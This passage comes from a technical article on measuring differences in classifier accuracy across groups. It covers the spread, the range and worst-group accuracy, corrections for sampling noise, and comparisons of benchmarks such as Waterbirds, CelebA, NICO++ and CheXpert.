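The spread gives the worst group's shortfall exactly when there are two groups, and it is still a useful guide when there are four or six. NICO++ has 360 groups, from 60 kinds of object in six kinds of setting. With that many, a spread of 5 points could mean that accuracy is nearly equal across groups or that the model is almost always wrong on one of them. The same spread therefore means different things on different benchmarks, which is another difficulty with setting a single threshold.

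### Other measures of disparity

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected the formulas that researchers and software tools use to summarise differences in performance between groups. They found no one using the variance, the square of the standard deviation, so they added it. All these measures tend to be too high when groups have few test examples. The measures can also rank the same models differently, as the two models with equal spreads show.

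| Measure, in percentage points | 95, 92, 88, 69 | 96.1, 96.1, 75.9, 75.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Largest minus smallest | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Average minus worst | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 8.5 | 10.1 |

The range, which is the largest accuracy minus the smallest, is the easiest measure to explain. It is the default in Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit for checking whether models treat groups equally. The spread is never more than half the range, and with four groups it is never less than about 35% of it, so the two measures can't give very different results.

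The range ignores every group between the two extremes. If the first model's accuracies changed from 95, 92, 88 and 69 to 95, 91, 89 and 69, the two middle groups would be closer together, but the range would stay at 26. The mean absolute deviation, which averages the distances from the mean without squaring them, would stay at 8.5. Only the standard deviation would fall, from 10.12 to 10.05. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2016), a survey of ways to measure how evenly a delivery company shares work among its drivers, counts this sensitivity as an advantage. The strong form of economists' transfer principle says that measured inequality should fall whenever a shift from a better-off party to a worse-off one narrows the gap between them. The standard deviation meets this condition, though the survey notes that decision makers may find it less intuitive than the range.

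This sensitivity doesn't help much in determining whether there is a real worst group, because it concerns groups in the middle. Average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy is a more direct measure. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports this gap alongside worst-group accuracy. *WILDS* uses the gap for CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. An ERM model averaged 92.2% accuracy but reached only 56.0% on the worst group, a gap of 36.2 points.

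The weakness of this measure is that it depends on how the researcher weights the groups in the average, as the Waterbirds figures showed. The spread avoids this choice by giving every group equal weight, but a researcher can do the same for the gap by subtracting the worst accuracy from $\bar{a}$, which gives $d$ itself instead of limits on it.

With only four groups, printing all four accuracies is better still. Lum and colleagues recommend summary measures mainly for cases where this is impractical, such as comparing many candidate models or breaking accuracy down by 40 languages.

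### Limits of the test

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs well-defined group attributes. Someone has to record the background of each photograph or the sex of each patient before a researcher can compute accuracy by group. If nobody has recorded the attribute that causes the errors, the model's mistakes may fall evenly across the groups that do have labels, and the spread in accuracy will then be small.

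Bell and colleagues also warn that outliers can influence a standard deviation. The warning concerns another of their tests, which uses the standard deviation to check whether a benchmark gives different methods different scores, but it applies equally here. In the first model above, the worst group accounts for 289 of the 410 in the sum of squares, or 70%. This sensitivity is partly desirable, since a group on which ERM fails is an outlier, but a group can also be an outlier because of wrong labels or a very small test sample. Bell and colleagues therefore distinguish between meeting a requirement and passing their test for it, and they recommend weighing several kinds of evidence.

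Even a large and accurately measured spread does not identify the worst group, because it would be the same if any two groups swapped accuracies. It also doesn't use the training counts, so it cannot show whether the worst group is a minority. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) gives an example with a related measure. Models produced sets of possible labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time, and the worst group was the one where this happened least often. That group made up 2.5% of the data used to set the size of the label sets on Waterbirds, but 47.5% on a resampled version of CelebA.

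The spread also does not show why a model does badly on a group. *WILDS* examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, using models to predict whether each person had one. Performance differed widely by race and location and was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the disparities. A small weight in the average loss cannot explain this pattern, and there is no sign that ERM reduced accuracy on these groups to raise it on others. *WILDS* suggests that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. A test based on the spread alone would still have counted this as a failure of ERM.

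Retraining can help to separate the two explanations. If a model trained on many more examples from the group does much better on it, the group is not simply harder. *WILDS* includes such a comparison for models that find heads of wheat in photographs. A model trained on European fields scored 49.6% on North American ones, where the wheat may grow more densely and be harder to pick out. Adding North American images to the training data raised that score to 63.3%, so difficulty alone could not explain the low result. For rare groups, however, researchers seldom have enough extra examples to run this check.

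## How much of a measured spread is sampling noise?

Measured accuracies differ between groups even when a model is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose four groups have 50 test images each. In every group, the model's true accuracy, the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar images, is 84%. On average it gets 42 of the 50 right, but it could easily get 39 in one group and 45 in another. The chance of getting the same number right in all four groups is about 0.2%.

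The standard error gives the typical size of this sampling noise. For a group with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test examples, it is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or 5.2 percentage points in this example. Halving it takes four times as many test examples. At the same accuracy, the standard error would be 1.4 points for each water-bird group in Waterbirds, with 642 test images, and 0.8 points for each land-bird group, with 2,255.

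### How noise adds to the variance

Lum and colleagues worked out how much this noise adds to the variance between groups. Write $p_g$ for the true accuracy of group $g$, $a_g$ for its measured accuracy and $e_g$ for the error $a_g - p_g$, which averages zero over possible test sets. Each group's distance from the mean then has two parts:

$$a_g - \bar{a} = (p_g - \bar{p}) + (e_g - \bar{e}).$$

Squaring this gives a cross term, which averages zero because the errors do. If the errors are independent between groups, the squares of $e_g - \bar{e}$ add up on average to $\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_g \sigma_g^2$. Dividing everything by $G-1$ gives

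$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(a_g-\bar{a})^2\right] = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(p_g-\bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sigma_g^2.$$

The expected variance of the measured accuracies is the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so noise makes groups look more unequal on average than they are. If the variance formula divides by $G$ instead of $G-1$, the noise term is a quarter smaller with four groups and almost unchanged with hundreds.

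Sampling noise can distort comparisons between attributes. Lum and colleagues imagine a developer who compares a text classifier's accuracy across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If 5,000 test examples were divided evenly in each case and true accuracy were 90% in every group, the measured spread would be about 1.6 points by age and 2.7 by language, so the model would seem to treat languages less equally than ages. In their simulations, noise inflated every measure of disparity more as they divided the same number of people into more groups.

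The remedy is to estimate the noise term and subtract it:

$$\hat{V} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(a_g-\bar{a})^2 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}\right).$$

The square root of $\hat{V}$ is the corrected spread. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became popular for measuring how much results vary between medical or social studies. $\hat{V}$ is cut off at zero because a variance can't be negative, but this makes the estimate slightly too high on average when the groups are truly equal.

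The estimated standard errors are unreliable for tiny groups. A model that gets all three examples in a group right has an estimated standard error of zero, although three examples are too few to estimate its true accuracy well. On average, $a_g(1-a_g)/n_g$ underestimates the sampling variance by a fraction $1/n_g$, which is 2% for a group of 50 but a third for a group of three. Dividing by $n_g-1$ instead of $n_g$ removes this bias, except for a group with one example, where the noise can't be estimated from that group alone.

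### Why an ordinary bootstrap goes wrong

A corrected spread is still an estimate, so it needs an interval to show its uncertainty. Researchers usually compute one with the bootstrap. They randomly draw $n_g$ examples with replacement from each group's test examples, recalculate the variance, and repeat this hundreds of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

The trouble is that the bootstrap starts from the measured accuracies, which noise has already pushed apart, and resampling pushes them further apart. If a group's true accuracy is 80% but its measured accuracy is 86%, the resampled accuracies vary around 86%. Over both stages, a resampled accuracy $a_g^*$ has the variance

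$$\text{Var}(a_g^*) = \underbrace{\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}_{\text{original sample}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}\left(1-\frac{1}{n_g}\right)}_{\text{resampling}},$$

which is almost twice the original noise. Take 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%. The measured spread is about 5.7 points, and the spread in a typical bootstrap sample is about 8 points. Subtracting the noise once from each bootstrap sample still leaves about 5.7 points, although the true spread is zero.

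Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers. Their double correction replaces the estimated noise for each group with

$$\frac{2a_g^*(1-a_g^*)}{n_g} - \frac{a_g^*(1-a_g^*)}{n_g^2}.$$

They tested it on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. True accuracy was either 80% in every group or evenly spaced from 10% to 90% across groups, which gives a true spread of about 23 points. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true variance.

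| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the intervals from the first two methods always excluded equality. These methods did better when the groups differed a lot, because the noise was then small compared with the true variance. In those cases, the double correction's intervals contained the true variance close to the intended 95% of the time. They did so more often for equal groups, probably because estimates are cut off at zero. When groups are equal, the true variance is zero, the lowest value an estimate can take, so an interval can miss it only by being too high.

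### A disparity that may not exist

The correction can change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues applied it to the Adult dataset, records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was 87.3% accurate on the rest. They then compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identifies, across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of the two.

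The uncorrected intervals for race and for age excluded zero, which would normally be strong evidence that the model identifies high earners more reliably in some groups than in others, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Much of the difference between the two sets of intervals comes from the smallest groups. People over 85 made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them count towards the true positive rate.

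The data are therefore consistent with the model treating the groups equally, but because some groups are so small, this is much weaker than showing that it does. A developer who relied on the uncorrected result might retrain the model to remove a disparity that does not exist, which Lum and colleagues warn could lower its performance for everyone.

### The correction applied to NICO++

Bell and colleagues describe no correction for sampling noise. Among their image benchmarks, this noise should matter most for NICO++, which has up to 360 groups with about 50 test images each. They report a spread of 11.14 points on NICO++. The calculation below is approximate and does not appear in their paper or in that of Lum and colleagues.

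Yang and colleagues give ERM's average accuracy over the groups as 84.0%. With 50 images, the standard error at that accuracy is 5.2 points, which is a variance of 26.9. Subtracting this from the measured variance of 124.1 leaves 97.2, so the corrected spread is about 9.9 points. Noise accounts for more than a fifth of the variance, but removing it lowers the spread by only about a ninth because the spread is the square root of the variance.

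This calculation overstates the noise in two ways. First, it assumes every group has an accuracy of 84%, which overstates the average squared standard error. Allowing for the measured differences between groups raises the corrected spread to about 10.0. Second, it ignores that Bell and colleagues average each group's accuracy over three training runs, which cancels part of the noise if the runs make different mistakes on the same images. In the extreme case where their mistakes are unrelated, the noise variance falls to a third and the corrected spread is about 10.7.

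Groups with fewer than 50 images have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test images for each combination of object and setting, or 18,000 across 360 groups, but the test set has 17,483. Their results confirm that some groups are smaller. Two of the training methods they compare have worst-group accuracies of 25.0% and 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images because every accuracy would be a multiple of 2%.

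We can use the total to check how much these groups could matter, although we can't tell from it how small they are. If 11 groups had three images each and the other 349 had 50 each, the total would be exactly 17,483. The average squared standard error would rise to about 39.7, and the corrected spread would be 9.2 points. Even then, most of the spread on NICO++ would reflect real differences between groups, whatever their cause.

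The correction hardly matters for benchmarks with a few large groups. With the group sizes of the Waterbirds test set, it would take less than 0.1 point off a spread of 12 points. But noise could account for a large part of a very small measured spread.

### The lowest of many noisy accuracies

Worst-group accuracy is more vulnerable to noise than the spread. Let $h$ be the group with the lowest true accuracy. The lowest measured accuracy can't be higher than the measured accuracy of $h$, so

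$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g a_g\right] \le \mathbb{E}[a_h] = \min_g p_g.$$

The published figure is therefore too low on average. It equals the measured accuracy of $h$ when $h$ comes last, and it is lower when sampling noise puts another group last. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them has an unlucky sample.

If each of 360 groups had 50 images and a true accuracy of 84%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 67% on average, 17 points below the true value. A reader could easily mistake this for a group on which the model fails. ERM's worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is much lower, at 37.6%, so noise in groups of 50 can't explain it.

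Sampling noise in smaller groups could produce a low worst-group accuracy without any real disparity. If 11 groups had three images each, a model with 84% true accuracy in every group would have a 54% chance of getting at most one image right in at least one of them. The worst-group accuracy would then be 33% or lower. Those 11 groups would make up 3% of all groups and 0.2% of the test images. They would change the corrected spread by less than a percentage point, but any one of them could determine the worst-group accuracy.

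Noise also affects the choice of hyperparameters. On NICO++, Yang and colleagues use 25 validation images per group, so the standard error for a group with 40% accuracy is almost 10 points. Of the 16 combinations of settings, the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy therefore ranks first partly by chance.

A researcher can avoid the downward bias by identifying the worst group on the validation images and measuring its accuracy on the test images. Bad luck that put the group last in validation then does not affect its test accuracy. But if the validation groups are small, the researcher may pick the wrong group and so overestimate the lowest true accuracy.

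### Very small and intersectional groups

Groups shrink quickly when researchers combine attributes, because $m$ two-valued attributes have $2^m$ combinations. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example with three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which make 2,592 groups. Many would contain a handful of people in any realistic test set, and in a group of one, measured accuracy is always either 0% or 100%.

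Leaving out small groups makes the statistics easier but removes the people the test is meant to protect. Kearns and colleagues instead keep every group, but multiply each group's gap from the overall accuracy by the group's share of the data before comparing the result with a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If the limit is one percentage point, a group with less than 1% of the data can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member.

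The weighting also discourages data collection. Suppose accuracy is 15% in one group and 85% overall. When the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 points, which is within the limit. If the developer collects more examples from the group and its share grows to 2%, the weighted gap becomes 1.4 points, and the same model now exceeds the limit.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose testing whether each group's accuracy meets a fixed minimum, allowing for the standard error of that accuracy. In their "optimist's" version, a model fails only if some group's accuracy plus 1.64 standard errors is below the minimum. In the "pessimist's" version, it passes only if every group's accuracy minus 1.64 standard errors is above the minimum.

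Suppose the minimum accuracy is 70%. With 50 examples from a group, a model fails the optimist's test if its measured accuracy is 58% or lower, and passes the pessimist's test if it is 80% or higher. Results between those figures are inconclusive. With 1,000 examples, the inconclusive range shrinks to roughly 68% to 72%. The pessimist's test gives a developer whose model is good enough a reason to collect more data, because the model is more likely to pass with a larger sample.

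These simple versions of the tests don't correct for testing many groups at once. If 360 groups all had a true accuracy exactly at the minimum, the optimist's test would wrongly reject about 18 of them. The tests also check whether every group's accuracy is adequate, whereas the spread measures how much accuracy differs between groups.

Instead of listing groups in advance, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, set a minimum group size. They ask how high the average loss could be in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data and is defined by chosen attributes $Z$, such as age and race. First they train a second model to predict the loss from these attributes, written $\mu(Z)$. If no two values of $Z$ give the same prediction, the worst-case loss is the average over the share $\alpha$ with the highest predictions:

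$$W_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(Z) \mid \mu(Z) \ge q_{1-\alpha}\right],$$

where $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the predictions exceed. They fit the second model on one part of the data and evaluate the loss on another, with a further correction for errors in the predictions.

One of their examples is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more when they considered age and race together than when they considered either alone. They suggest an $\alpha$ of 5% for these data, which is the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The method avoids estimating a separate accuracy for every tiny group, but it gives no guarantee for groups smaller than $\alpha$, so a model could still be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the patients.

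### Variation between training runs

With more test data, we could measure one trained model's accuracy on each group more precisely, but retraining with a different random seed would produce a different model. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% for ERM on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds. Overall accuracy varied by only 1.7 points.

All three runs used the same test images. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, sampling noise in a group of 642 would make the measured accuracies vary by only about 1.8 points. Most of the variation must therefore come from real differences between the models. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy varied by only 0.2 points. Its smallest group has 7,846 training images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

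Three runs are too few to measure this variation well. If accuracies are normally distributed across seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to about six times the reported figure.

When the question is whether ERM consistently fails on a group, variation between training runs is another source of noise, and averaging over $R$ runs divides its variance by $R$. On Waterbirds, this reduces the standard deviation from 4.7 points for a single run to 2.7 points for the average of three. But people who use a system deal with one trained model, and a good average over other seeds does not help them if that model came from an unlucky run.

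The correction for sampling noise does not remove variation between runs. Adding another term for that variation may not work, because the formula assumes that errors in different groups are independent. A run that relies more on the background is likely to do worse on both groups where bird and background conflict, and better on the other two. Estimating the effect of this variation on the spread properly requires the accuracy of every group in every run.

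Variation between runs also limits comparisons between training methods. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.2% on Waterbirds in the same experiments, 2.1 points above ERM. That difference is smaller than the 2.7-point uncertainty in ERM's average. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of an ERM network on balanced data, reached 89.0%, a gain far too large for variation of that size between seeds to explain.

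## On which benchmarks does standard training leave a clear worst group?

Bell and colleagues tested eleven benchmarks and found ERM spreads of 0.65 to 35.68 points. Nine of the benchmarks come from SubpopBench, and they built the other two to check the method. Citybirds is constructed like Waterbirds, but with city streets or farmland as backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants groups photographs by continent, which a network can hardly detect.

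The last column of the table, from the same paper, gives the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 22 training methods. It measures how well a benchmark separates those methods.

| Benchmark | What the model predicts | Attribute | ERM spread over groups | Spread over methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Which of two classes a handwritten digit belongs to | Colour of the digit | 35.68 | 22.45 |
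| CheXpert | Whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality | Patient's race and gender | 31.52 | 22.94 |
| CelebA | Whether a celebrity is blond | Gender, as annotators perceived it | 23.61 | 13.90 |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Demographic group mentioned | 19.40 | 8.06 |
| Citybirds | Water bird or land bird | Urban or rural background | 15.57 | 11.01 |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land background | 12.65 | 5.31 |
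| NICO++ | Which of 60 kinds of object, plant or animal | One of six settings, such as grass or water | 11.14 | not given |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Negation words | 10.81 | 10.89 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 9.84 | 2.95 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animal or plant | Asia or Europe | 6.47 | 2.96 |
| ImageNetBG | Which of nine kinds of object | None recorded | 0.65 | 2.16 |

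Each spread implies a minimum difference between the best and worst groups. Even if Bell and colleagues divide by $G-1$, the formula that gives the larger spread, the difference is at least about 62 points on Coloured MNIST, 60 on CheXpert, 41 on CelebA, 22 on Waterbirds, 11 on Animals vs. Plants and one on ImageNetBG. ImageNetBG has no recorded attribute, so its nine classes serve as the groups.

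ImageNetBG is the only benchmark that Bell and colleagues reject for having too small a spread. Among the other ten, no obvious cutoff separates benchmarks with a clear worst group from those with a doubtful one. Four have spreads between 9.84 and 12.65, close enough that different random seeds might change their order.

Waterbirds, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants have the same number of images in each group, but their spreads in accuracy between groups are 12.65, 15.57 and 6.47. As in the example of bird shape and background, group sizes alone do not determine the spread.

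### Average and worst-group accuracy

A model can have a large spread at any level of accuracy, so we also consider the accuracies. Yang and colleagues report three for ERM: the average over all test examples, the adjusted accuracy (the mean over groups, each counted equally) and the worst-group accuracy. The adjusted and worst-group accuracies together limit what the spread can be, and the table compares those limits with the published spreads.

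| Benchmark | Average (%) | Adjusted (%) | Worst group (%) | Spreads these figures allow | Spread from Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.1 | 86.9 | 62.6 | 14.0–17.7 | 23.61 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 | 77.7 | 63.7 | 3.6–17.9 | 19.40 |
| Waterbirds | 84.1 | 83.1 | 69.1 | 8.1–16.3 | 12.65 |
| NICO++ | 84.5 | 84.0 | 37.6 | 2.4–27.2 | 11.14 |
| MultiNLI | 80.9 | 79.7 | 66.8 | 5.8–16.3 | 10.81 |
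| MetaShift | 91.3 | 89.3 | 82.6 | 3.9–8.4 | 9.84 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.2 | 77.2 | 68.9 | 2.5–13.9 | not tested |
| ImageNetBG | 88.4 | 88.4 | 81.0 | 2.6–9.2 | 0.65 |

For example, CelebA's four group accuracies average 86.9% and the lowest is 62.6%, so the other three must add up to 285. The spread is smallest when each of the three is 95%, and largest when they are 100%, 100% and 85%. It is therefore between 14.0 and 15.3 points if we divide by $G$. Dividing by $G-1$ raises the upper limit to 17.7, which is still well below 23.61.

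Seven benchmarks have figures from both papers, and on four of them the published spread is outside the limits. It is above the upper limit on CelebA, CivilComments and MetaShift, and below the lower limit on ImageNetBG, where the lower limit assumes that the same class came last in every run. The two papers must therefore describe different runs.

A difference in method may explain the high values. For these results, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best the method could do. Bell and colleagues chose settings on the validation set, which gives the worst group less of an advantage. If the other three CelebA groups also scored 95% in their runs, a spread of 23.61 would mean the worst group's accuracy was about 41% or 48%, depending on the formula used for spread. The difference in method can't explain the low value on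 ImageNetBG.

A benchmark's spread from one paper and its accuracies from the other should therefore not be treated as describing the same model. Both papers still support the conclusion that the worst group is much clearer on CelebA than on MetaShift. On CelebA, the worst group has 62.6% accuracy, against an average of 95.0% for the other three. The gap on MetaShift is real but much smaller, with 82.6% for the worst group and an average of 91.5% for the other three.

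### Newer measurements, including X-rays

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERM had an average accuracy of 89.8% on CheXpert, a medical imaging dataset, but an accuracy of 31.2% on the worst group. The groups were the same as in SubpopBench.

Worst-group accuracy on CheXpert depends heavily on how the model was trained. Yang and colleagues found 41.7% and 59.2% in two experiments with the same type of network. Even the higher figure is about 30 percentage points below the average accuracy that Li and colleagues report.

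ERM leaves a smaller gap on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a hospital in Boston, than on CheXpert, which comes from a hospital at Stanford. Yang and colleagues used the same task for both and divided both into groups by race, gender and diagnosis. On MIMIC-CXR, ERM's worst group was only 9.3 points below the average. The smallest group makes up 2.6% of the training images in MIMIC-CXR and 0.3% in CheXpert, though the collections also differ in other ways.

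In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly colour and label were linked in Coloured MNIST.

| Strength of the link in training | ERM average (%) | ERM worst group (%) | Group DRO worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38.2 | 30.9 | 73.1 |
| 90% | 31.9 | 7.8 | 72.7 |
| 95% | 41.1 | 10.1 | 70.7 |
| 99% | 50.7 | 8.5 | 38.7 |

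ERM's worst-group accuracy falls sharply as the strength of the link between colour and label rises from 80% to 90%. It then stays near 10%, varying no more than it does between seeds. Group DRO classified over 70% of the worst group's digits correctly at every strength except 99%, so the digits were not simply too hard to read. ERM's average accuracy is also low, mostly below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. A model can do worse than guessing if it relies on colour and most test images have the colour that went with the other label in training.

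ERM's worst-group accuracy also depends on the network. Yang and colleagues trained eleven image networks that differed in architecture or pretraining, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 40.4% to 59.2% on CheXpert. Among five language models on CivilComments, it ranged from 14.7% for GPT-2 to 66.2% for BERT. The spreads that Bell and colleagues report therefore depend on both the benchmark and the network, and using another network could change how the benchmarks rank.

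There are fewer independent measurements of ERM on these benchmarks than papers reporting its results. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a new training method on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and Coloured MNIST, but its main comparison takes ERM's results from earlier publications. Park and colleagues copy the SubpopBench figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. When several papers give the same worst-group accuracy for ERM, they may all be quoting the same three training runs.

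### Is the worst group also the smallest?

The usual account of ERM's failure says that the worst group should be a minority group. Park and colleagues derive this in a theoretical model. Let $C$ measure how strongly the classifier relies on core features, such as the shape of a bird, and $S$ how strongly it relies on the spurious feature. The two signals agree in the majority groups and conflict in the minority groups. The error rates are then

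$$E_{\text{minority}} = \Phi\left(\frac{S-C}{2}\right), \qquad E_{\text{majority}} = \Phi\left(\frac{-S-C}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $C=3$ and $S=1$, the minority error is 16% and the majority error is 2%. If $S$ rises to 3, the minority error becomes 50%. The minority is worse off whenever $S$ is positive, meaning that the classifier uses the spurious feature in the direction it had in training. Park and colleagues describe the opposite case as rare.

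Real groups can also differ in other ways, such as how blurred their images are, so the question needs checking on each dataset. Published averages settle it for some of them. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the test set, its mistakes alone cannot exceed the total number of mistakes. With average accuracy $A$ and worst-group accuracy $W$, this means

$$w \le \frac{1-A}{1-W}.$$

**CelebA.** The worst group can make up at most 4.9/37.4, or 13.1%, of the test images. In the training set, blond men make up 0.9%, blond women 14.1%, and each of the two groups without blond hair more than 40%. If the test set has similar proportions, only blond men are few enough to be the worst group. Yang and colleagues also report that ERM's accuracy averaged over the two hair colours was 93.4%, which rules out blond women more firmly, because that average could not have exceeded about 82% if ERM had recognised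 only 62.6% of them. The worst group is therefore blond men, the smallest group.

The Waterbirds test set contains 4,510 land birds and 1,284 water birds. An average accuracy of 84.1% and an adjusted accuracy of 83.1% imply accuracies of 84.9% on land birds and 81.3% on water birds. If the worst group, at 69.1%, had consisted of land birds in every run, the other, equally large group of land birds would have needed an impossible 100.7%. The worst group therefore consisted of water birds in at least one run. It was most likely water birds on land backgrounds, the smallest group in training, although the averages do not identify the background.

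**NICO++.** In at least one of the three runs, the worst group must have had fewer than 50 test images, because with 50 the average accuracy could be 37.3% or 38.0% but not the published 37.6%. Yang and colleagues left any combination of object and setting with fewer than 75 images out of the training set, so ERM was trained on no examples from this group.

**CheXpert.** Given the accuracies that Li and colleagues report, the worst group can make up at most 14.9% of the test images. It therefore cannot be the largest group, which has 30.9% of the training images, but it could be any of many others.

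ImageNetBG has no minority group, because its nine classes are equally large. The ordinary average, which gives larger groups more weight, is higher than the adjusted accuracy by 7.7 points on CivilComments, 2.0 on MetaShift, 1.2 on MultiNLI and 1.0 on MIMIC-CXR. Larger groups therefore tend to be more accurate on all four benchmarks, though the tendency is weak on the last three. The averages do not identify the worst group, which could still be one of medium size.

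ERM doesn't always do badly on a very small group, however. Li and colleagues reversed the CelebA task, so that the model predicted gender and hair colour became the attribute. The four groups and their sizes stayed the same, and blond men, the group ERM fails on in the original task, were still 0.9% of the training images. ERM's average accuracy was 98.6% and its worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, so it classified at least nine in ten blond men correctly.

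### Where remedies make a difference

Bell and colleagues also require a benchmark to have Discriminative Power, meaning that different training methods should get different worst-group accuracies on it. A benchmark on which every method scores 80% can't help anyone choose between them. They test this with the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, shown in the last column of the first table.

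Benchmarks with a large ERM spread generally have high Discriminative Power. Bell and colleagues call the correlation strong, and their published figures give a coefficient of 0.93 across the ten benchmarks with both numbers. NICO++ is missing from their results table, but including the value of 5.8 they calculate for it elsewhere from the SubpopBench results barely changes the correlation. The coefficient falls to 0.81 without Coloured MNIST and CheXpert, which are far above the others on both measures.

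Such a correlation is expected, because remedies have little to fix where ERM does not fail. Worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the mean over all groups, so a method that does not raise that mean can improve the worst group by at most the gap between the two under ERM. In the SubpopBench results, this gap was 6.7 points on MetaShift, and the best method improved worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points over ERM. On CelebA the gap was 24.3 points, and deep feature reweighting could gain 27.8 because it also raised the mean from 86.9% to 92.3%.

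However, the ERM spread between groups does not reliably predict how much the available remedies will differ. MultiNLI and MetaShift have similar ERM spreads, 10.81 and 9.84, but the standard deviation across methods is 10.89 on MultiNLI and only 2.95 on MetaShift.

High Discriminative Power also doesn't prove that any remedy works, since methods that lower worst-group accuracy increase it too. On MetaShift, most methods in the SubpopBench results have worst-group accuracies between 81% and 86%. The exception is Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model and uses it to reweight the training of a second one. It reached 73.1%, 9.5 points below ERM. Leaving it out cuts the standard deviation roughly in half, so much of MetaShift's modest Discriminative Power comes from a method that did worse than ERM.

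Bell and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could satisfy ERM Failure without having Discriminative Power, although they found no example. NICO++ comes close, because ERM clearly does badly on some of its groups and so do all the methods meant to replace ERM. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 37.6%, and the best of the other methods reaches only 43.3%. Two methods that retrain the network's last layer score between 23% and 24%, and without them the standard deviation across methods falls from 5.8 to about 3.

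## What does a very small spread show?

Bell and colleagues reject ImageNetBG because its ERM spread is only 0.65 points, which they take as a sign that the dataset has no real worst group. A small spread reflects well on ERM if the model is accurate on every kind of image, but the spread can also be small because the model fails equally often in every group, or because the groups do not separate the images it gets wrong from the ones it gets right.

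### The construction of ImageNetBG

Xiao and colleagues created the dataset in 2020 to measure how far image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes and marked where each object was so that they could remove or replace the background. The IN-9L version keeps the ordinary photographs, while Mixed-Rand puts each object on a random background from a different photograph, so a bird might appear against a street.

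According to Yang and colleagues, SubpopBench trains on 183,006 images from IN-9L and tests on 4,050 from Mixed-Rand. Each of the nine classes has 20,334 training images and 450 test images. The backgrounds are not labelled, so there is no attribute to combine with the class label, and the nine classes are the only groups.

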